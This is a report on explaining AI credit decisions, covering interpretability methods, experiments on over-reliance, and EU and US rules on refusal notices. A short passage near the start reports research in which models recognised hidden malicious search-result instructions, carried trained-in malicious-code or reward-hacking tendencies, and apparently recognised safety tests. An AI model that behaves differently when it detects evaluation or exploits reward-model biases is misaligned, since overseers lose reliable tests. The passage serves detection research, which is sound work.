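J is a table of numbers showing how much each final activation changes, on average, when each earlier one changes slightly. To read a new set of activations h, researchers multiply it by J and then apply the model's usual last step, which converts final activations into a probability for every token. Averaging over many prompts helps separate the model's general readiness to use a word from how it uses that word in one sentence.

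The lists can contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When a model read search results that contained hidden malicious instructions, the list showed that it had recognised an attack. The words "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the lists for a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" appeared for another trained to exploit the biases of reward models.

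During safety evaluations, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in a model's internal activity. When Gurnee and colleagues removed that activity, the model showed some harmful tendencies it had not shown before. A model may therefore do well on a test partly because it recognises that it is being tested. A lender that tests a model on obviously invented loan applications could have the same problem.

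The lens covers only concepts that match a single token, although the researchers have begun to extend it to phrases. Its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of a model's layers, and much of a model's processing never appears in it. The words it lists also don't show why a model made a decision. If "postcode" ranked highly while a model assessed a loan, the lender would still have to change the corresponding activity inside the model to find out whether it affected the decision.

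### Access to the model's internals

All these methods require the model's activations, and most also require its parameters. A business that rents a closed model gets neither, so it can't use these methods. The provider can use them, as Google does with its probes, but the customer then has to trust the provider's report of the results.

Open-weight models solve the access problem, because a business can run them on its own computers and record everything. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for tracing popular open-weight models, and *J-Space*, an article by outside writers, reproduces a small Jacobian lens example on an open model. But the business still needs people who can use these tools, and it would have to repeat much of the work whenever it changed models, because each probe or SAE is trained on one model's activations.

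A company that rents a closed model can't solve this problem by examining an open one instead. Rakuten's detector works because personal data is in the message itself, so any capable model can help find it. The reasons for a decision, however, depend on the model that made it. Llama's activations might show how Llama would assess a loan application, but not why a rented model refused it.

Even with full access to the model, a lender that wants to know whether religion affects its decisions would do better to start by comparing decisions on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's religion. Internal methods are more useful when nobody knows which fact to change, because they can reveal an unexpected feature or word that suggests what to test next.

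## Do explanations help people decide when to rely on AI?

A lender benefits from explanations only if the people who read them make better decisions. The loan officer in the earlier example must decide whether to override the model's refusal. An explanation might reveal the model's mistake, but it might also make a mistaken refusal look reasonable. Researchers test which happens by giving participants AI advice with and without explanations, then comparing how often participants follow the advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

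### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is overriding it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both mistakes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) measure over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept. Someone who accepts 16 of 20 wrong answers has an over-reliance rate of 80%. This rate is harder to measure with language models because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, their answers may be partly correct or subjective.

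An explanation can increase people's trust in an AI without improving their judgement. Suppose the loan officer reviews 100 difficult applications, and the model gets half of them right.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, officer agrees | 35 | 40 |
| Model right, officer overrides (under-reliance) | 15 | 10 |
| Model wrong, officer agrees (over-reliance) | 15 | 20 |
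| Model wrong, officer overrides | 35 | 30 |
| Times the officer agrees with the model | 50 | 60 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 70 |

The explanations make the officer 10 percentage points more likely to agree with the model, whether it is right or wrong. The officer gets five more decisions right when the model is right and five more wrong when it is wrong, so the number of correct decisions stays at 70.

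The same change would look like an improvement if the model were more accurate. If the model were right about 80 of the 100 applications, and the officer's agreement rose by the same 10 points on both right and wrong answers, correct decisions would increase from 70 to 76. But the officer would be no better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, and could have got 80 right by accepting them all.

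### The earlier experiments

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier studies in which explanations improved people's performance. In every one, the AI would have done better alone than with people involved. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people identified 51% correctly by themselves and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone got 87% right. In a study of loan defaults, the AI's help closed only about two-thirds of the gap between people's accuracy without help and the AI's.

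Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence (its estimated chance of being right). Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the review or a short written argument for the LSAT answer. About 100 people took part in each version of each task, and those judging reviews earned a bonus for scoring higher than they could by copying the AI.

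On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. When Bansal and colleagues added highlights chosen by LIME, the figure was 88%, not a significant difference. Explanations brought no significant gain on the book reviews or the LSAT either. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as in the loan officer's table.

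On the book reviews, however, people did somewhat better on the AI's mistakes when they saw explanations. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were obvious, so participants learned to rely on the AI less. The researchers also tried showing the evidence for both possible answers when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

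Other researchers tried to make people think harder before accepting advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes an experiment with "cognitive forcing functions", design features that discourage quick acceptance, such as a delay before the explanation appears. These features reduced over-reliance significantly more than showing explanations alone did. People who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone likes demanding mental work, benefited most.

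However, Vasconcelos and colleagues note that the forcing functions also made people less willing to accept correct answers. Participants did best with the designs they least liked and trusted, so a business that chose software by staff preference could easily pick the wrong version.

### Making answers cheaper to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people often over-rely on AI because they decide that checking its answer isn't worth the effort. People can accept the AI's answer, work out their own, or use the explanation to check the AI's. They are more likely to check when checking is easy and a mistake would be serious. For instance, few people would send their boss an automatically suggested reply to an important email without reading it.

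A simple inequality captures the idea. Checking is worth the effort if

p × q × B > C

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, q is the chance that checking will correct the mistake, B is the benefit of avoiding the mistake and C is the cost of checking. Suppose the model is wrong 10% of the time, checking corrects 80% of its mistakes, and the officer would spend 30 minutes to avoid one mistake. Checking a case is then worth up to 0.1 × 0.8 × 30 = 2.4 minutes. The officer has good reason to use an explanation that takes one minute to check, but not one that takes ten. If the model improves until it is wrong only 2% of the time, checking is worth less than 30 seconds.

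Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five online experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. Its suggestions were right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. The explanation highlighted the AI's path through the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

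In the first experiment, which had 340 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI in the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve unaided. Explanations made no detectable difference in the small or medium mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted this for the small mazes but had expected a reduction in the medium ones. In the second experiment, some participants got the same path as written directions, such as "left, left, up", which they had to trace themselves. They over-relied about as much as people who had no explanation.

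Making the mistakes more obvious reduced over-reliance further. In one version, the path turned blue after it went through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. With so few people, the true rate may not be zero. Over-reliance also fell when the payment for each correct maze rose from one cent to 50 cents. In the last experiment, people put a higher value on explanations that were easier to understand or came with harder mazes.

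### Explanations written by language models

A language model's explanation can persuade people even when the model's answer is wrong, but recent experiments suggest that the explanation's effect on their decisions depends heavily on the task.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three small experiments. In the first, 27 people chose the missing piece of a visual pattern. They answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either text from a language model or a heatmap showing which parts of the picture had influenced the AI.

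When people saw the AI's answer, their average accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, and their confidence went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a scale of 1 to 5. The explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 but left their accuracy about the same, at 48.8%.

In the second experiment, 100 people solved similar puzzles, and the AI got about 60% of them right. People without AI help got 24.6% right, and the groups with help got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding text, heatmaps or the AI's probability for each option made no significant difference. People who read a language model's explanation corrected 16% of the AI's mistakes, while those who saw probabilities corrected 38%. With 20 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance.

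The third experiment used LSAT questions and had a very different result. Cohen and colleagues divided 80 people into four groups and again chose questions so that the AI was right 60% of the time.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI's correct answers | Corrected the AI's mistakes | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
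| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the language model's explanations agreed with the AI more often when it was right and corrected it more often when it was wrong, so the explanations did more than increase trust. This was the only group that did better than the AI alone, though it still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. The other three groups did worse than the AI alone.

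The accuracy gain was statistically clear despite the small groups. The evidence that people corrected more mistakes is weaker, because the paper reports identical test statistics for corrections and accuracy, probably by mistake.

Giving people sources they can check can also help. *PaperTrail* (2026), a paper about a tool for checking answers on scientific literature, summarises an earlier study in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. In that study, verifiable sources reduced over-reliance on incorrect answers and supported appropriate reliance on correct ones.

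### The FCA's experiment on credit decisions

Explanations also have to help applicants notice lenders' mistakes. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the FCA and the University of Warwick, tested this with 8,860 UK adults. Each participant imagined being five different credit card applicants and chose whether to accept or challenge each decision. Participants knew that an algorithm had helped the lender and that the algorithm could make mistakes. They earned money for correct judgements.

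Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation:

- a data list, with all the information available to the algorithm, where it came from and the average for past applicants;
- the main factors the algorithm had used, with their importance and whether each had helped or harmed the application;
- a combination, with the main factors plus their sources and averages;
- the combination plus the rule behind the decision.

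The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces the letters. One letter includes the rule that the algorithm accepts people with fewer than 0.5 debt collection accounts and fewer than 0.5 late payments in the past two years, which means none of either.

Two of the five decisions were correct. In a third, the lender refused an applicant over a debt collection account, though the applicant's profile showed none. In the other two, the data was right but the algorithm's logic was poor. It refused one applicant because of debt collection accounts, ignoring an income of £180,000 and low use of credit, and refused the other without considering an income of £280,000.

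The table shows the share of participants who judged each case correctly, along with their opinion of the explanation. Figures after the first column are percentage-point differences from the data list.

| | Data list | Main factors | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
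| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal based too heavily on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored a relevant fact | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |
| Thought the information was sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |

Naming the main factors made the wrong data slightly easier to spot, perhaps because people had fewer facts to look through. It made the faulty logic harder to spot, and adding the rule made it even harder. Still, people who saw these explanations felt more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision. They had also learned something about the algorithm, because 83% to 85% could identify its most important factor, compared with 67% of those who saw the data list.

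Belton and colleagues hypothesize that a stated rule encourages people to check whether the lender followed it instead of asking whether it is a good rule. The experiment didn't test what participants were thinking, but the hypothesis fits the large drop in the two cases where the algorithm had correctly followed a bad rule.

Three of the four refusals were mistakes, so an explanation could have scored well just by making people suspicious. This seems unlikely, because all four groups accepted the correct refusal about equally often. But the applicant in that case had four recent debt collection accounts and had used 96% of their credit limit, and a less obvious case might have shown a difference between the groups.

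The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it shows which formats did better than others but not whether any of them did better than no explanation. It also used a simplified algorithm, and participants could challenge a decision with a click. A real applicant would have to contact the lender and give a reason, and might not bother even after spotting the mistake.

### Does the cost of checking explain the results?

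Vasconcelos and colleagues' account explains many of these findings. It fits the maze results best, as expected, because they designed the mazes to test it. They also use it to explain why Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from explanations. They argue that assessing an argument about an LSAT question takes roughly as much effort as answering the question, so the explanation saves little work. The account may also explain the results of Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, because people had to match a written explanation to a picture, much as they had to match written directions to a maze.

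Cohen and colleagues' LSAT result is harder to explain. The language model's explanations helped a great deal on the kind of question where Bansal and colleagues had found no benefit, and they worked much better than the experts' explanations. Perhaps they were easier to check. Participants rated them clearer, at 4.40 out of 5 against 3.70 for the experts'. But researchers can't properly test whether explanations help more when they are easy to check if they decide which ones were easy after seeing which ones helped. They need to measure how easy explanations are to check separately, for example by timing how long people take to find a planted mistake.

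The FCA experiment shows that the account also has to specify what people are checking. People could easily check the decision rule against the applicant's data, but this showed only that the algorithm had followed its rule. To find the faulty logic, they had to ask whether the applicant was a good risk. The data list was better suited to that question because it showed an income of £280,000 next to the average of £43,166.

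*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports similar results from two experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which people classified tabular data or text with help from simple AI models. Showing people similar past cases improved their performance in both experiments, but highlighting the features that mattered to the AI did not. Unlike highlighted features, which only show what influenced the model, similar cases give people some evidence about the right answer.

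The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. They suit tasks where the information needed to check the answer already exists, such as finding an income on a payslip or a rule in a refund policy. They are less promising for predicting whether someone will repay a loan. An explanation can help a loan officer check the debt figure against the file, but nobody can check the prediction until the borrower repays or defaults.

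### How far the results apply at work

None of these experiments studied people doing their own jobs. Bansal and colleagues, Vasconcelos and colleagues and the FCA all recruited participants through online panels, and Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their mazes lack some realism.

Loan officers might do better than these participants because they know more about the task. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a doctor who recognises flawed reasoning in an explanation that a layperson finds convincing. Professionals may also stand to lose more than a small bonus if they make a mistake, which should make them more willing to check.

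Other differences make over-reliance more likely at work. In the experiments by Bansal, Vasconcelos, Cohen and their colleagues, the AI was wrong between 16% and 40% of the time. Staff who use a more accurate system will find fewer mistakes and have less reason to keep looking. Bansal and colleagues also told participants after each answer whether it was right. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and will never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The maze explanations were also unusually helpful because each wrong answer came with a visible break in the path, while a list of SHAP values has no equivalent warning.

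The size of an effect in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to its size in a particular workplace. The finding that explanations can increase confidence without improving decisions is more likely to carry over, since it appeared with both visual puzzles and credit letters. A business should at least not treat its staff's approval of an explanation as evidence that it works.

A business can run its own trial by randomly giving some staff explanations and others only the AI's answers. It should record how often each group accepts right answers as well as wrong ones, because a design that made people reject everything would eliminate over-reliance but make the AI useless. The trial may need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of wrong answers that staff accept, the business would need about 385 wrong answers in each group. If the AI is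 wrong in 5% of cases, that means about 7,700 cases per group, and more if some employees are much more trusting than others. Planting known errors in test cases, such as a debt figure that contradicts the applicant's file, would require far fewer cases, although staff may be more careful if they know they are being tested.

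## What explanations does the law require?

A lender may have to explain why it refused credit even if explanations don't improve anyone's decisions. In the European Union, people can seek an explanation under data protection law, consumer credit law and the AI Act. In the United States, lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. EU data protection law and US credit law both require the stated reasons to be the real ones, but neither prescribes a way to test whether they are.

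### A phone contract for €10 a month

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer, whom the courts call CK, complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company replied that it had already told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

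According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had counted equally towards it. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this didn't let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had met its obligation. CK challenged that decision, and a Vienna court asked the CJEU what the company still had to tell her.

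The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that it did. The company has to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Providing only an algorithm or formula isn't enough, nor is describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible.

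According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the press release does not use that term. The lender in the earlier example could write: "We refused your application because you have both high debt and a short credit history. With low debt, or with a longer history, you would have got the loan." This letter identifies the data, how they combined and what would have changed the decision. A list of SHAP values would reliably identify only the data.

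### Checking whether the explanation is true

The Vienna court had good reason to doubt what Dun & Bradstreet had told CK. The information she received showed very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment had led to her being treated as unable to pay €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who concluded that the company should disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex;
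- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

To let CK check this information, the company would also have to provide a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The formula and her values would let someone recalculate her score, and the list would help show whether the company used that formula. However, the list would contain other people's data.

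The Vienna court therefore asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can check that it is accurate. It reasoned that companies could otherwise give incorrect information, which would make the right useless. The CJEU said the right of access must enable people to check that their data are correct and that the company processes them lawfully. It also required the explanation to describe the procedure "actually applied", so a clear description of a different procedure doesn't satisfy the GDPR.

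The right therefore includes faithfulness, but the short, plain explanation the CJEU wants is harder to check than the formula it considers insufficient. An expert could recalculate the score from the formula and CK's values, but CK can't recalculate it from a plain-language letter. Anyone who can rerun the model can easily verify a statement about how different data would have changed the score, but CK has no way to rerun it.

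A public authority may be better placed to verify an explanation. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The authority or court would hold material that could help verify an explanation, although deciding what to disclose is a different job from testing the model.

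### Who owes an explanation to whom

The GDPR gives people a right to information about the logic of decisions "based solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU interpreted "based solely" broadly in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. Górski (2026) explains in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the rule covers an outside company's score if the business making the decision "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the rule by having a loan officer approve whatever score arrives.

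Other EU rules cover more decisions that are only partly automated. The Consumer Credit Directive requires an explanation whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems.

| Rule | Who owes it | Who receives it | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
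| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The company responsible for the data processing, such as a credit scorer | A person affected by an automated decision | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences of the processing |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | A consumer whose assessment involved automated processing | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
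| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider | The deployer | What the deployer needs to interpret the system's output and use it properly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | A person who considers that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

Article 13 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for the design of high-risk AI systems and the instructions that come with them. The instructions must include information such as the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, features that help explain its output. They are for the business using the system, and a rejected applicant can't use Article 13 to demand an explanation.

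Article 86 entitles the applicant to an explanation from the deployer, even if the deployer rents the model and barely understands it. The deployer might write that an AI system produced a risk score, and that a loan officer considered the score and refused the loan because of high debt. That letter would describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it wouldn't reveal whether debt had much effect on the score. The deployer could argue that the letter is sufficient, because Article 86 refers to the elements of the decision and not to the workings of the model.

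Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether Article 86 helps people who apply for loans. It applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive takes precedence in credit scoring, while Günther and colleagues use a refused loan applicant as their example of someone who may have rights under Article 86. The wording leaves some room for both views, since Article 86 could still apply to credit that the directive doesn't cover. Article 86 is likely to matter more in recruitment, where the directive doesn't apply.

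### When the AI Act's duties begin

The EU changed the Act's timetable in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Providers of credit and recruitment systems therefore have until then to comply with Article 13, which follows the same timetable as the record-keeping duty described earlier.

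It is less clear whether the delay applies to Article 86. Shortly before the EU published the final text, *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explained that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still stood and that the Omnibus postponed only individual obligations and certain categories of system. Article 86 is in the Act's chapter on remedies, separate from the requirements for high-risk systems, so a delay to those requirements would not necessarily delay the right to an explanation. But the right applies only when a high-risk system listed in Annex III is used, and Cuatrecasas describes the new date as applying to those systems generally.

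The right may therefore have applied since August 2026, or it may not apply until December 2027. A deployer that assumes the later date could be refusing requests it already has to answer.

Article 26(11) separately requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* reports a grace period for this duty. If Article 86 already applies during that period, some people could have a right to an explanation without knowing that AI was involved.

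### Adverse action notices in the United States

A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice with its "principal reasons". The duty also covers refusals to increase existing credit and certain unfavourable changes to it. The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The duty comes from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules.

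The official interpretation of Regulation B comes closer than the EU rules to defining a faithful explanation. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. They trace the requirement to two purposes, discouraging discrimination and helping applicants to correct errors and improve their chances next time. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves, but this works only if the reasons are true. Otherwise, a lender could refuse someone because of a protected characteristic and blame their debt.

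A lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Citing "level of debt" may be enough, without any indication of how much less debt would have led to approval, so the applicant learns less than they would from a good counterfactual explanation.

The official interpretation doesn't require any single method of selecting reasons, but it gives two examples. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just qualified, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Like the choice of baseline in SHAP, the choice of comparison group can change which reasons come first. In the earlier loan example, a SHAP comparison with people who only just qualified ranks credit history first, while a comparison with all applicants ranks debt first, so a notice with only one reason would give a different reason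 in each case.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, clarified in circulars 2022-03 and 2023-03 that lenders using complex algorithms must still give accurate reasons. It withdrew both circulars in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. Shanklin and colleagues note that the duty comes from the statute and the official interpretation, which the withdrawal left unchanged. Lenders therefore cannot treat the withdrawal as permission to send vaguer notices.

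In 2026, the CFPB also removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because it had a worse effect on a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The new rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. A lender using a complex model must therefore still identify the factors behind each refusal, but it has less reason under Regulation B to find out whether those factors disadvantage one group more than another.

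A lender that uses a language model to make credit decisions should be especially careful about copying the model's stated reasons into a notice. The loan experiments described earlier showed that those reasons may leave out what changed the decision. A notice based on them could give a reason that is unacceptable under the official interpretation, even if nobody at the lender meant to deceive the applicant.

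### One bank's procedure for choosing reasons

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a four-step method for selecting the reasons in a notice, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Shanklin and colleagues examined which of the method's choices the law supports.

1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant would understand. Several measures of past borrowing, for example, could become "credit history".
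2. Choose an approved reference profile to compare with the applicant.
3. Use Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap, to divide the difference between the two scores among the factors. This is the Shapley calculation with a single reference person as the baseline.
4. Put the factors with the largest contributions in the notice.

The score here is the model's estimated chance of default, converted to log-odds. Shanklin and colleagues show that the method has an implicit standard of faithfulness. If there are m factors and the notice N names k of them, the standard is

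faithfulness of N = Corr( s(x) − s(x with D replaced), |N ∩ D| / k )

D is a group of factors whose values the tester replaces with the reference person's. The first quantity is how far the applicant's score then falls, and the second is the share of the notice's reasons that the tester replaced. A notice does well if replacing more of its reasons tends to produce larger falls. The tester chooses groups with probabilities proportional to

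1 / [ C(m, |D|) × |D| × (m − |D|) ]

where C(m, |D|) is the number of groups of the same size as D. Among notices of equal length, this ranks them exactly as their average B-Shap contribution does.

The law offers some guidance on the reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so it makes sense to compare the applicant with someone the lender approved. One official example uses people who only just qualified, and applicants will learn more about where they fell short from that comparison than from one with an ideal borrower. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference close to the cutoff. The Wells Fargo researchers' method allows this, but their illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input.

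A reference close to the cutoff can still produce an unhelpful notice. In the loan example, the notice would name only the short history, even though clearing the debt would also have got the applicant the loan.

The law gives less guidance on factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a credit applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

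| Factor | B-Shap contribution | Fall in score if the applicant fixes only this |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |

B-Shap divides the combined effect equally, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But fixing either of the other problems would lower the score more than fixing either of those two. If the lender would approve the loan once the score fell by 3.5, fixing one of the omitted problems would be enough, but fixing only one of the named problems would not. The applicant's credit use might even be recorded incorrectly, and the notice would give them no reason to check it.

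The lender could instead rank factors by the effect of fixing each one alone, but this fails in other cases. Suppose the score rises by 4 if an applicant has one or both of two problems, and this applicant has both. Fixing one changes nothing because the other remains, so each problem gets zero and the notice might omit both. B-Shap would give each 2.

Regulation B doesn't specify which treatment is correct. Dividing a combined effect avoids counting it twice, but the law doesn't define principal reasons as the factors with the largest shares of a score. The aim of helping applicants favours naming the problems that would make the most difference if fixed, but it doesn't give a complete rule for finding them. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using B-Shap needs to justify ranking reasons by their shares and show how the resulting notice helps applicants.

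They don't examine other choices, such as whether to group related measures, which could easily change the notice. If three measures of past borrowing each contributed 1.5 in a model without interactions, none would make the list above on its own, but together they would contribute 4.5 and come first. Their analysis also assumes that the model and its cutoff make the decision alone. If a loan officer refuses someone because of a fact the model didn't use, B-Shap can't find that reason.

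### Should the law require a justification instead?

Górski argues that businesses should give consumers a justification as well as a technical explanation. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge has to state the facts, identify the relevant law and show how the conclusion follows. Nobody expects the judge to describe the brain activity behind the ruling, even though intuition or mood may have affected it. A judge who relies on an expert also can't just report that the expert decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard.

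Górski argues that most explanation methods serve developers who want to find faults or improve a model. When researchers showed lawyers the output of LIME, SHAP and a similar method for neural networks, the lawyers weren't sure what to make of it. A consumer has even less use for a table of weights. Górski calls treating such output as compliance a "regulatory fiction", because the business meets a formal requirement without giving the consumer anything to act on.

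A justification would also deal with a problem that faithfulness can't solve. A lender might truthfully name the fact that led to a refusal, even though it had given that fact far too much weight. In the FCA's experiment, stating the algorithm's rule made such faulty logic harder to notice. If the lender also had to defend the rule, the applicant and the lender's own staff might notice the weakness more easily.

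But a good justification can have nothing to do with why the decision was made. Suppose a model refuses an applicant because of their religion, and the applicant also has high debt. The lender could send a letter that cites the debt, refers to its lending policy and explains convincingly why indebted people are more likely to default. Each statement would be true, but the letter would conceal unlawful discrimination. Shanklin and colleagues identify this danger in their account of the US notice, and it is why Regulation B requires lenders to cite the factors "actually considered or scored".

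A prejudiced judge can write a flawless ruling, and an appeal court that reads only the ruling may never discover the prejudice. Nobody can make the judge decide the same case again with the defendant's religion changed and no memory of the first hearing, but it is easy to test a model this way. Accepting a well-argued letter explaining a model's decision without such a test would give up one of the few advantages a model has over a human decision-maker.

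Górski wants a broad right that includes technical explanations too, and he recognises that an explanation can give someone evidence that a model discriminates by age. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the consumer should receive. He is right that the letter should contain reasons a person can understand and dispute, but it is dangerous to let the lender choose those reasons without checking them against the model.

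That check would matter more if language models wrote the justifications, as he suggests they could, from the facts of the case and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to reduce mistakes. The lender can check the letter's reasons with the paired tests described earlier, changing the debt or the applicant's religion in copies of the application. The applicant can't run these tests, but a supervisory authority or a court's expert could if they had access to the model.

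## What can an auditor check?

Auditing an AI system means checking it against stated requirements and reporting the result, which requires some access to the system. For example, a court's expert needs some access to a lender's model to find out whether a refusal letter gives the real reason. What an auditor can establish varies greatly depending on what the system's owner lets them see.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the main levels of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's parameters and activations and train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and tested the system, such as documents, code and training data. A business that has used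 a model for some time can also give the auditor records of past decisions and their outcomes.

The table shows what an auditor could establish about the lender's model with each kind of access. The third column contains sweeping claims, which an auditor can refute with one clear counterexample but usually can't confirm by checking examples.

| What the auditor has | Can confirm | Can refute but not confirm | Can't settle |
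|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | The lender has a testing policy and recorded a test in March | "We always follow our testing policy" | How the model treats applicants |
| Queries | The model refused one test applicant and approved another who differed only in religion | "Religion never affects a decision" | Whether approved borrowers will repay |
| Past decisions and outcomes | 4% of last year's borrowers defaulted | "The risk estimates are accurate for every group" | Whether refused applicants would have repaid |
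| Model internals | Suppressing a postcode feature reversed one decision | "The model has no hidden faults" | How loan officers use the score |

More of one kind of access doesn't make up for a lack of another. An auditor who has every parameter of a model still can't tell from them how the developer chose the training data.

### Documents and certificates

Casper and colleagues argue that documents help an auditor choose better tests. If the documents show that a developer trained a model on the judgements of an unrepresentative group, the auditor can look for that group's biases. An auditor who has seen the developer's test results can concentrate on what the developer didn't test. Training data is also worth examining, because researchers who went through widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked.

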